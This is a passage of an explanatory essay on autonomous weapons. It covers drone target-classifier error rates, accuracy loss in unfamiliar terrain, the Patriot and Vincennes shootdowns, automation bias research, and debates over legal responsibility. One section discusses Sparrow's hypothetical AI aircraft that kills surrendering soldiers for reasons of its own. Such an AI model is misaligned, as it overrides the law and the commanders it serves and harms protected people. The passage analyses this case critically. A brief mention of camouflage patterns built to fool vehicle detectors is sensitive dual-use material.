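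A gunner who identified vehicles no more accurately than the classifier would make the same share of mistakes if he judged each vehicle in isolation. But he would probably notice that hardly any army traffic was left, and become more doubtful when a vehicle looked military. The drones apply the same threshold on both days unless somebody changes it.

Whether the first day's attacks were lawful depends on how certain an attacker must be about a target, and the military manuals that Sari compares differ on this. Norway's permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. The drones meet this standard on average on the first day, when 83 percent of their attacks hit military vehicles, but they would fail it once only four military vehicles were left. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and 83 percent may not be enough. Sari prefers a standard that varies with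 the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

The ICRC would reject the attack on both days. It considers an attack indiscriminate if the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. With 200 civilian vehicles and an error rate of 2 percent, the chance that the drones attack at least one is about 98 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). By this standard, the officer could use the drones only where there was almost no civilian traffic, such as on a road inside a military base.

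### Do test results hold in new places?

The officer's figures of 95 and 2 percent would come from tests, and accuracy can fall sharply when the surroundings change. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a program to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images, which aircraft can take at night and in any weather. The program identified 96.8 percent of vehicles correctly on sandstone and bare soil, the terrain in its training images, but only 22.8 percent among factories, city streets and woods. Guessing would have scored 2.5 percent.

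To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the program on the background alone. It still scored 75.6 percent in the familiar places, where the background was enough to identify most vehicles, but only 6.9 percent in the new ones. When it was given only the vehicles, its score in the new places rose from 22.8 to 30.8 percent, so the background had been causing errors there. Viewing angle also affected accuracy, which averaged 57 percent when the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest one in training and 26 percent when it differed by 45.

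Naming one of 40 models is much harder than telling a tank from a bus, and this is a preprint by a single author, so 22.8 percent is not an estimate of how a weapon would perform. But the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) also describes radar images as highly sensitive to changes of sensor, resolution and viewing angle. Shaya also found that when the program had training images from the right angle for most types but not for a few, it usually mistook those few for the others. If a weapon's library contained mostly military vehicles, the same tendency could make it attack unfamiliar civilian ones.

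Camouflage causes similar trouble in ordinary photographs. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its performance fell substantially on 303 real pictures of vehicles under foliage, nets and multispectral covers. Using an image generator to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures raised the detector's score, on a 100-point scale, by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for nets, but only 4.4 for multispectral covers. Most of the pictures were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicles were easy to find but hard to tell apart, so a drone high above a forest may have a harder task. An army can also prepare only for camouflage that it knows about. Patterns designed specifically to fool a detector lowered its score from 99.5 to 38.2 across several kinds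 of weather and season, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026).

An army may not notice such a decline until it uses the weapon in a war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that has learned from many landscapes but that its developers test only in temperate Europe. As they keep adjusting it to do well there, it may get worse in the tropics without their knowing. If an unfamiliar landscape reduced detection in the road example from 95 to 70 percent and raised the error rate on civilian vehicles from 2 to 6 percent, the first day's drones would attack 14 military vehicles and 12 civilian ones. Almost half of the attacks would be mistakes, but the officer's manual would still list the rates as 95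 and 2 percent.

### Proportionality: what this truck is worth today

Even a drone that never mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one could cause unlawful harm, because the rule of proportionality also protects the people nearby. Engineers can program the weapon with its warhead's blast radius, a map of buildings and an instruction to avoid anything shaped like a person. These help it estimate the harm, but a camera can't show who is inside a house.

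The military gain on the other side of the comparison can change while the drone is in the air. If a truck is carrying the last shells to a battery and the battery withdraws, the truck becomes a much less valuable target, but it looks the same to the drone's sensors.

The attacker can sometimes count the gains from several strikes together. If drones attack the radars of one air-defense network so that bombers can get through, the ICRC accepts that each strike may be judged in light of the whole operation. But it wouldn't allow this for unconnected trucks driving down the same road. The officer would have to justify each of those strikes separately, without knowing where it will occur.

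Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once a person or machine has chosen a particular target, which with these drones happens after launch. He sees three ways to comply. The drone can send its data to a person who judges whether the attack would be proportionate, but this takes time and requires a working radio link. The drone can make that judgment itself, but lawyers agree almost unanimously that present AI isn't capable of this. Or engineers can program the drone to break off its attack whenever it detects anything civilian nearby, so that no proportionality judgment is needed. This option needs the least sophisticated software, but such a drone would be of little use near a town and could hardly avoid all damage to civilian property.

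Breaking off the attack is the most credible of the three options for a drone without a radio link. The drone then has to detect a person standing by a truck rather than judge whether destroying the truck justifies harming that person, and engineers can at least measure how often it fails to detect someone.

### Precaution: who can still call it off

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The gunner can do so until he pulls the trigger. A machine can also follow some rules for stopping. The Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, and engineers can make a drone destroy itself when its hour is up. But such rules cover only events that somebody anticipated. If a ceasefire begins at 2:30, or a line of refugees turns onto the road, the officer has to reach the drones by radio, which jamming may prevent.

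The ICRC doesn't regard built-in safeguards as sufficient on their own. It also argues that a weapon's limits don't excuse an attacker's failure to take a precaution. If the officer had another weapon that let her cancel the strike or warn civilians first, the law might require her to use it. On the road outside the village, that weapon could be a drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect, if the cable were long enough.

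Sari agrees to a point. He thinks people must help verify a target when they can do so with more confidence than a machine, all else being equal. But what is "feasible" also depends on military needs. If the target would escape during a human check, he would let the machine do all of the verification, as long as it was reliable enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. The ICRC would give speed far less weight as a justification, because the attacker chose a weapon too fast to supervise. Its position is easier to accept for a truck on a road, which a second drone can often watch, than for a missile that will hit a ship in thirty seconds.

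### Would machines obey the law better than soldiers?

So far the gunner has been calm and decent, but many soldiers in war are tired, afraid or angry. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command praised robots in 2005 by saying, "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid." *Warfare* quotes him and cites research suggesting that up to 45 percent of American soldiers and 60 percent of marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

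In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually behave more ethically than soldiers in certain narrow situations, though he did not claim that the weapons of his day already did. Soldiers often shoot too early because they fear that hesitation will get them killed. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait for stronger evidence before firing, even if the delay gets it destroyed. It also doesn't take revenge, and its recordings could expose crimes that a unit would rather hide. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each planned attack against coded rules of war and blocks it unless the rules permit it.

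His argument about fear is strongest for infantry in close combat. But most targets there are people, and the weapon would have to recognize surrender and injury, which software does worst. Software recognizes vehicles much better, but the person the weapon replaces in an attack on vehicles is often a drone pilot several kilometers away, who has less reason to panic.

Calm also doesn't help if the orders are bad. In Abraham's account of Gaza, senior officers decided how many civilians the army could kill along with each militant, and a machine without fear or anger would have applied the same limit. A soldier can refuse an order, though many don't. The ethical governor could also block an attack, but the army that gives the orders controls the governor's rules.

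A vengeful soldier endangers the people near him, but a flaw in the classifier affects all 30 drones, and an enemy who discovers the flaw or hacks the software can exploit it repeatedly. Engineers can, however, correct a flaw in every drone at once, while no commander can remove anger from all his soldiers at once. Recordings expose crimes only if the army keeps them and lets investigators see them, and armies can already record what pilots and gunners do.

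Soldiers' crimes do not prove that machines would do better. Proving it would take a trial in which soldiers and machines faced the same scenes, including people who were wounded or surrendering, and apparently nobody has published one.

### What limits would achieve

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, and would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off wherever feasible. Armies already observe similar limits with most such weapons, which they use mainly against missiles, radars and warships.

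The table applies some of these limits to the first day on the road, again with invented figures. In this example, the 20 military vehicles are parked, civilian traffic passes evenly through the hour, and the drones find the parked vehicles quickly.

| Limit on the drones | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that hit civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original order | 19 | 4 | 17% |
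| Ten minutes instead of an hour | 19 | 0.7 | 3% |
| A depot area with 15 military and 10 civilian vehicles | 14.3 | 0.2 | 1% |
| At most five attacks | 4.1 | 0.9 | 17% |
| Tanks only (5 of the 20), which the software confuses with 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4% |

A time limit reduces the number of civilians who drive past and means the officer's information is more recent. A smaller area helps only if it contains fewer civilians per target. A limit of five attacks doesn't change the share that are mistakes, but it lets the officer check the results before she launches more drones, so she can find out after one wrong strike instead of four that the software is failing.

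Each limit makes the weapon less effective. Drones that search for only ten minutes will miss a convoy that arrives after twelve, and drones restricted to tanks will not attack the trucks that supply the tanks. Commanders can choose limits to suit the place, which is an argument for leaving the figures out of a treaty. But the right figures depend on how many civilians are in the area, and an officer can know this only if somebody has checked the area recently.

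The limit on target types would mostly hold armies to what they do now, but the ICRC sees growing military interest in a wider range of targets. The Geneva experts' draft of December 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, which would allow attacks on tanks and radars but not on civilian trucks that an army has borrowed. The draft report they discussed in 2026 no longer included this restriction. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked them to restore it, giving the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to its normal route before the weapon strikes. Purpose-built army trucks would remain in dispute, and Ukraine's drones often target them on Russian supply routes.

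## Does a human in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

Limits on area, time and type of target take effect before a weapon flies. Armies also rely on a human in the loop, but this safeguard fails if the person doesn't notice the machine's mistake, and it can do harm if the person rejects the machine's output when it is correct.

The first failure is automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports it among crews of the Patriot air defense system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the system for more than 35 years. Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine gave no alert. The opposite failure, too little trust in the machine,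 is often called algorithm aversion. An operator who blocks an interceptor because he wrongly takes an incoming missile for an airliner can lead to as many deaths as one who shoots down an airliner.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

The computer in the Patriot air defense system classifies objects by their flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode a human is "in the loop" and must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a human "on the loop" stops it.

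At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which a device on friendly aircraft is meant to answer automatically with a code. They got no answer and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

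According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two estimates may count from different moments.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighboring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second type of IFF query.

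The crew checked the system's classification by asking the object for an IFF reply again. This added little, because the system had already used the missing reply to classify the object. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

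### A second look that failed

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This was meant to give people time to check again. On 2 April, while this rule was in place, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of what happened differ. According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command center, which recorded it as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the other units "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command center ordered two missiles launched.

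According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), electromagnetic interference had caused the radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the command center, wanting only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or forgot, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile, and the interceptor steered toward the F/A-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the shot in flight, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight.

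Neither Central Command's version nor Hawley's supports the idea that adding a person to the chain automatically adds a check. In Central Command's version, three groups of people agreed because they shared an error, as two warning sensors can. In Hawley's, a man who had the power to prevent the launch did not understand what his order would do.

American Patriot units fired on 11 occasions in that war, and two of these, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared some 41,000 coalition flights with the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots engaged, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The two mistakes amount to about one per 20,000 flights. Most crews therefore never shot at a friendly aircraft and had little in their own experience to make them doubt the screen.

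### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a fatal mistake even though the ship's sensor data were right. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft.

The ship's Aegis system detected the Airbus shortly after takeoff. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history command, describes the mistakes that followed. An operator picked up a military IFF code, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground, and attached it to the airliner. A sailor checked the published schedule for the flight but missed it, partly because the room was dark and the airport was in another time zone. The captain, William Rogers, came to believe that an F-14 was approaching.

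Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. But the computer had matched the airliner with a track from another American ship, USS Sides, and adopted that ship's number, 4131. It had given 4474 to an American jet that was descending toward a distant carrier. Rogers heard that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The airliner was climbing, as his ship's own radar data showed.

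Rogers had less than five minutes to act after learning of the possible threat, and he decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of falling altitude. Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people aboard.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. He thought the altitude error was probably not decisive, because the ship was already in a gunfight, the aircraft had ignored radio warnings, and even at 13,000 feet it could have come down to attack. According to Cox, other officers blamed Rogers's aggressiveness. Investigators at the time could not explain the report that the aircraft was descending. Cox suggests that the reused track number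 caused it. If he is right, the crew misread correct radar data, partly because of how the computer numbered tracks.

Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. It was climbing steadily, it gave off no radar emissions typical of an F-14, and it didn't react when he aimed his missile radar at it. But he assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, knew more than he did, so he kept his assessment to himself.

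### What experiments can measure

Accidents show how people fail, but experiments can also measure how often, because the experimenters know which advice is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Some also followed its wrong advice even though their instruments contradicted it.

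In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to air defense, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. The study compared different people, so it does not prove that teaching operators about AI would change their reliance on it in the same way. Still, the results give an army reason to worry about operators whose only AI training is a short introductory course.

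Experiments with volunteers can show whether advice changes people's answers and whom it sways most, but they can't provide an error rate for a Patriot crew. A volunteer loses nothing by making a mistake, while the crew in Kuwait thought a missile was about to kill them. Crews know their equipment far better than volunteers do, which should help, but they may also have spent months learning to trust it. An experiment also has to include enough errors to count, whereas in Iraq a friendly aircraft was shot down about once in 20,000 flights. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the accidents, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which an hour-long session at a screen can't reproduce.

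### One hundred targets

In an example with invented figures, software nominates 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each target and looks at fresh pictures catches 8 of the 10 errors, while one who has a minute for each catches 2.

| Review | Targets nominated | Wrong targets attacked | Right targets rejected | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
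| None | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Fifteen minutes each | 100 | 2 | 0 | 2% |
| One minute each | 100 | 8 | 0 | 8% |
| One minute each, longer list | 1,000 | 80 | 0 | 8% |
| Fifteen minutes each, but only the machine's data | 100 | 7 | 0 | 7% |
| Distrustful reviewer | 100 | 1 | 30 | 2% |

The careful reviewer needs 25 hours to check the list, and the hurried one needs an hour and 40 minutes. If the headquarters uses the time saved to review ten times as many targets, 80 wrong ones get through instead of 2. A human has still approved every attack, so on paper nothing has changed. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, note that time pressure can make oversight "more formal than meaningful". An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, a third of the hurried reviewer's one minute.

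The fifth row assumes that 7 of the 10 mistakes come from outdated entries in a database, as at Minab, and that the reviewer checks the targets against the same database. He can catch only the other 3, however long he takes. The Patriot crew that repeated the IFF query had a similar problem, because the second query could fail for the same reason as the first.

The distrustful reviewer approves only one wrong target but also rejects 30 right ones. For a list of buildings, the army might accept this and come back with better evidence. If the targets were incoming missiles, 30 of them would get through.

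Better software may not help if it makes the reviewer less alert. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 8 of 10 wrong target nominations, so 2 get through. An upgrade then cuts the wrong nominations to 4, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds any, starts to skim and catches only 1, so 3 get through. Hawley observed this kind of complacency among people who had watched an automated system work well for a long time.

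### Remedies, and how they fared

The Army's inquiry into the Patriot accidents criticized training that consisted of "rote drills". Hawley wanted crews to practice on difficult and misleading cases until they knew when to doubt the system. The Army added cases like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen the courses much. Hawley reported that, as of 2017, similar incidents still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

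In 2006, a Patriot unit ran the most realistic trial of a remedy, testing new software and a larger command post meant to give more people a fuller view of the situation before anyone fired. Hawley found that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". But the unit's training had gone badly, so the test is weak evidence against the command post itself.

Laboratory results on training are mixed too. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing events the system failed to flag). A trained reviewer might therefore get better at rejecting a wrong target nomination but still overlook a vehicle that the software missed. Two people working together were as likely as one to make either kind of error.

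In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, another experiment published that year, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both kinds. This result is the best available evidence for making officers log their reasons for approving a target, though the experiment did not test a log. A log would probably help only if somebody reads it and asks questions. If officers can choose "matches target profile" from a menu, they will soon select it without thinking about their reasons.

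Displaying uncertainty has also worked in a simulator. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter reported in 2006 that pilots flying in icing conditions stalled less often when their decision aid displayed a continually updated confidence figure. This helps only if the figure is accurate, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar landscape.

A clearer display can help even without a confidence figure. After the Vincennes inquiry, Crowe suggested that the ship's large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. The word "ascending" next to the airliner would have contradicted the report Rogers heard, though it would not have corrected the F-14 label.

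Independent information addresses the problem more directly. The British board thought the Patriot crew would probably have recognized the Tornado with a wider view of the air traffic. Carlson independently reached the correct judgment, but Rogers never heard it. A simple rule would have a second ship or analyst report an identification before learning the first one's. That would also have slowed the mutual reassurance that Central Command described in the F/A-18 case.

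A minimum review time is practical. At 15 minutes per target, 25 people could review 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day. But a reviewer can wait out the 15 minutes without looking at anything. An army could test for this by planting false targets in the list and counting how many its reviewers catch, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. It would need a reliable way to remove the false targets before anyone fired.

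No published evidence shows that any of these remedies helps crews catch more mistakes in combat. Navies still shoot down their own aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea while drones and cruise missiles were attacking its strike group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

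### When waiting costs lives

Defenders of automation reply that a slow check can also kill people. In 1987, the year before the Vincennes accident, Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In Iraq in 2003, Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

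After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley writes that this practically removed Patriot from the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. There were no more missiles to shoot down, so nobody died because of the rule. Hawley has little faith in people as monitors but still supports near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, because operators could not keep up if they insisted on deciding each shot.

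Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that people control a weapon better through its design, its testing and their orders than at the moment of firing. They compare this with how many Western officers lead soldiers, stating an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk and leaving the details to subordinates. They regard demanding control over each action as micromanagement that will make less sense as machines become more capable.

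The Tornado accident partly supports them. If somebody had narrowed the computer's criteria to the missiles Iraq possessed, as the British board thought they should have, the crew might never have had to make a decision. But people also make mistakes before a war, and those mistakes can go uncorrected for longer. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and according to Hawley neither the software upgrades nor the training fully dealt with the problem. Designers were also unlikely to have planned for a Tornado with a dead IFF meeting a battery without its communications equipment. The comparison with soldiers has limits as well, because officers delegate to subordinates whose judgment they have reason to trust. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they consider whether machines can satisfy several of the principles of this style of command.

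How much control a person should have therefore depends on what the system might hit and how quickly it must act. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control because friendly flights had heavily outnumbered enemy missiles. In a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, operators would have good reason to run the same battery automatically. Time pressure is a much weaker justification for rushing to bomb a building that has stood in the same place for years.

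## Who answers for a machine's killing, and is it wrong in itself?

When soldiers kill the wrong people, an investigator can ask them what they saw and why they fired. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the officer who launched it can explain that decision, but not why the weapon selected those targets. Some philosophers conclude that it is wrong for armies to use such weapons, however accurate they become. Others argue that armies may have a duty to use them.

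### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. This problem is often called the responsibility gap, a term from a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them for a reason of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that there would be nobody to charge here:

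1. A war is just only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers do not qualify. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
3. The commander does not qualify. An officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land off target, but if a machine really chooses its own targets, punishing the officer means punishing her for decisions she did not control.
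4. The machine does not qualify, because punishment has to make the offender suffer and a machine cannot suffer in the way that matters.
5. Armies therefore may not use such weapons.

### Does each step hold?

Sparrow bases the first step on respect. He writes that we treat enemy soldiers "like vermin" if nobody takes responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that courts cannot prosecute war crimes unless they can identify the people responsible. He accepts that war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

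A person can be responsible for a death by being answerable for it, and so having to explain it and perhaps make amends, or by being blameworthy, so that punishment is fair. Respect for the dead requires that someone be at least answerable. But the relatives of a soldier who dies in a lawful attack can't demand that anyone go to prison for it. Sparrow rules out the commander because punishing her would be unfair. That reason concerns only blame, so she could still owe the families an explanation. This narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it for an atrocity like the one in his example, where the relatives would rightly want more than an explanation.

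Sparrow's argument that programmers are not responsible for the killing is sound if they tested the weapon properly and disclosed its limits. He agrees that negligent programmers would be to blame.

The step about the commander is the most disputed, and it applies to fewer weapons than people often assume. Sparrow is writing about machines that form and revise their own "desires", "beliefs" and "values". He says existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A Harpy that dives on a radar signal, or a drone that matches silhouettes to a stored profile, has no goals of its own, so by his reasoning the officer who launches it can answer for it.

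*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that the machine Sparrow describes is incoherent, because either it really makes decisions and is responsible for them, or it doesn't and the people behind it are responsible. Sparrow's paper already answers this with the example of child soldiers. They make decisions, and the adults who send them into battle don't fully control them, but they understand too little to deserve punishment. He thinks machines could be in the same position for a long time.

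The law on child soldiers also suggests a way to close the gap. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Using the children was itself a crime, so the judges did not have to trace each killing to him. States could make it a crime to release a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict. Armies would then have to do without such weapons, as Sparrow wants, but if an army used one anyway, somebody would be responsible.

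The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges Sparrow's claim that nobody can punish a machine, and looks for grounds on which punishment might make sense. Sparrow anticipated this kind of objection. He argued that a machine whose suffering moved us as a person's does would be a person in the moral sense. Losing it in battle would then be as bad as losing a soldier, so the army would gain nothing by replacing soldiers with such machines. No weapon now in service is close to being a machine of this kind.

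A version of the responsibility gap can also arise with a human in the loop. Sparrow's example is a fighter pilot who relies on software to label aircraft as friend or foe. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 approved the shot, and US Central Command found that they had acted within the rules.

### The ambulance

Suppose an officer sends an autonomous drone to attack military trucks on a stretch of road over the next half hour. Her staff have watched the road for days and seen only army supply traffic, so activating the drone is lawful. Twenty minutes later, an army ambulance turns onto the road. It has the same chassis as the supply trucks, and dried mud covers the red cross on its roof. The software classifies it as a truck, and the drone kills the driver, a medic and two patients.

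The law of war protects ambulances, including military ones, and attacking one intentionally is a war crime. The officer did not intend to attack one, so a court could convict her only for recklessness, meaning that she knowingly took an unreasonable risk. International courts have differed on whether that is enough. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's overview of doctrines that might make individuals answerable in such cases.

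In reply to Sparrow, Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command solves the problem, because armies already distribute responsibility among many people. In the ambulance case, the officer would answer for choosing the road and the time, her superiors for allowing such drones there, and the developers for the software. This describes how armies work, but each person can also blame the others.

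Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of an office. A general who had signed such an agreement would take the blame for the ambulance even if he had done nothing wrong. The relatives would know whom to blame, but they might see him as a scapegoat. Punishing him would still be less unfair than punishing an officer who had never accepted that responsibility.

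A state also answers for what its forces do, even when no individual has committed a crime. It can pay compensation, publish an investigation and change its procedures, which a convicted lieutenant could not do. But if everyone took all feasible precautions, the strike may not have broken the law, and any payment would be voluntary. States often avoid admitting fault, as the American administration did for months after the strike on the school in Minab.

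Another approach is to design weapons and institutions so that a responsible person always exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for this:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If the vehicle were an ambulance, the system would have to recognize this and hold its fire.
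- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects.

Under the tracing condition, a person can be responsible for a harmful act because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is to blame because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. In the same way, an officer can be to blame for a strike she could no longer stop.

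The drone fails the tracking condition for the ambulance, because it responds to the shape of the chassis instead of the vehicle's military role. Whether the case meets the tracing condition depends on what people knew:

| What investigators find | Who can fairly answer for the strike |
|---|---|
| The officer knew that ambulances used the road | The officer |
| The developers knew that the software confused ambulances with trucks and hid this from the army | The developers |
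| The developers disclosed the flaw and left it to officers to allow for it, but the officer, poorly trained, thought the software could recognize ambulances | Nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition |
| Everyone tested, warned and checked properly, and the mud was bad luck | Nobody is to blame, but the state still owes an explanation |

The third row shows the kind of gap that worries Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The developers who understand the weapon don't feel responsible for its use, and the officer who does feel responsible doesn't understand the weapon. They reject the view that following NATO's targeting procedures is always enough for control, because a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without making sure that she does. An investigator could still blame whoever neglected the officer's training, so this gap comes from bad organization, which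 an army can correct.

The fourth row becomes harder to claim with each strike. If an army knows from experience that one such mission in 50 hits an ambulance, hitting another isn't bad luck, and whoever decided the rate was acceptable can answer for it. Investigators can tell which row applies only if the army keeps records, which were missing in the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

The two conditions do not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon can't recognize ambulances, and uses it because he doesn't care, has meaningful human control of it in this sense but is guilty of a crime. Whose reasons a weapon should track is also open to dispute. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes that meaningful human control has remained vague and contested in law.

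### Is death by machine an insult to the victim?

Some critics object that killing by machine violates human dignity, even if someone answers for every strike. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have power over human life. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing a person is justified only if a human being has considered the particular case and judged it necessary. A program can compare a man's outline with a stored pattern, but it does not understand that he has a life to lose. Heyns and Asaro both conclude that letting a program decide to kill him treats him as an object, even if a human soldier would have made the same choice.

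An artillery shell doesn't understand this either. Defenders of the objection reply that the shell is only a tool and that the gunner understands what he is doing. But gunners often fire at coordinates without knowing who is there. If it is enough for the gunner to understand in general that his shells will kill people, then an officer who launches an autonomous weapon understands just as much. If the gunner has to consider each victim, then by the same objection much of ordinary warfare is wrong too.

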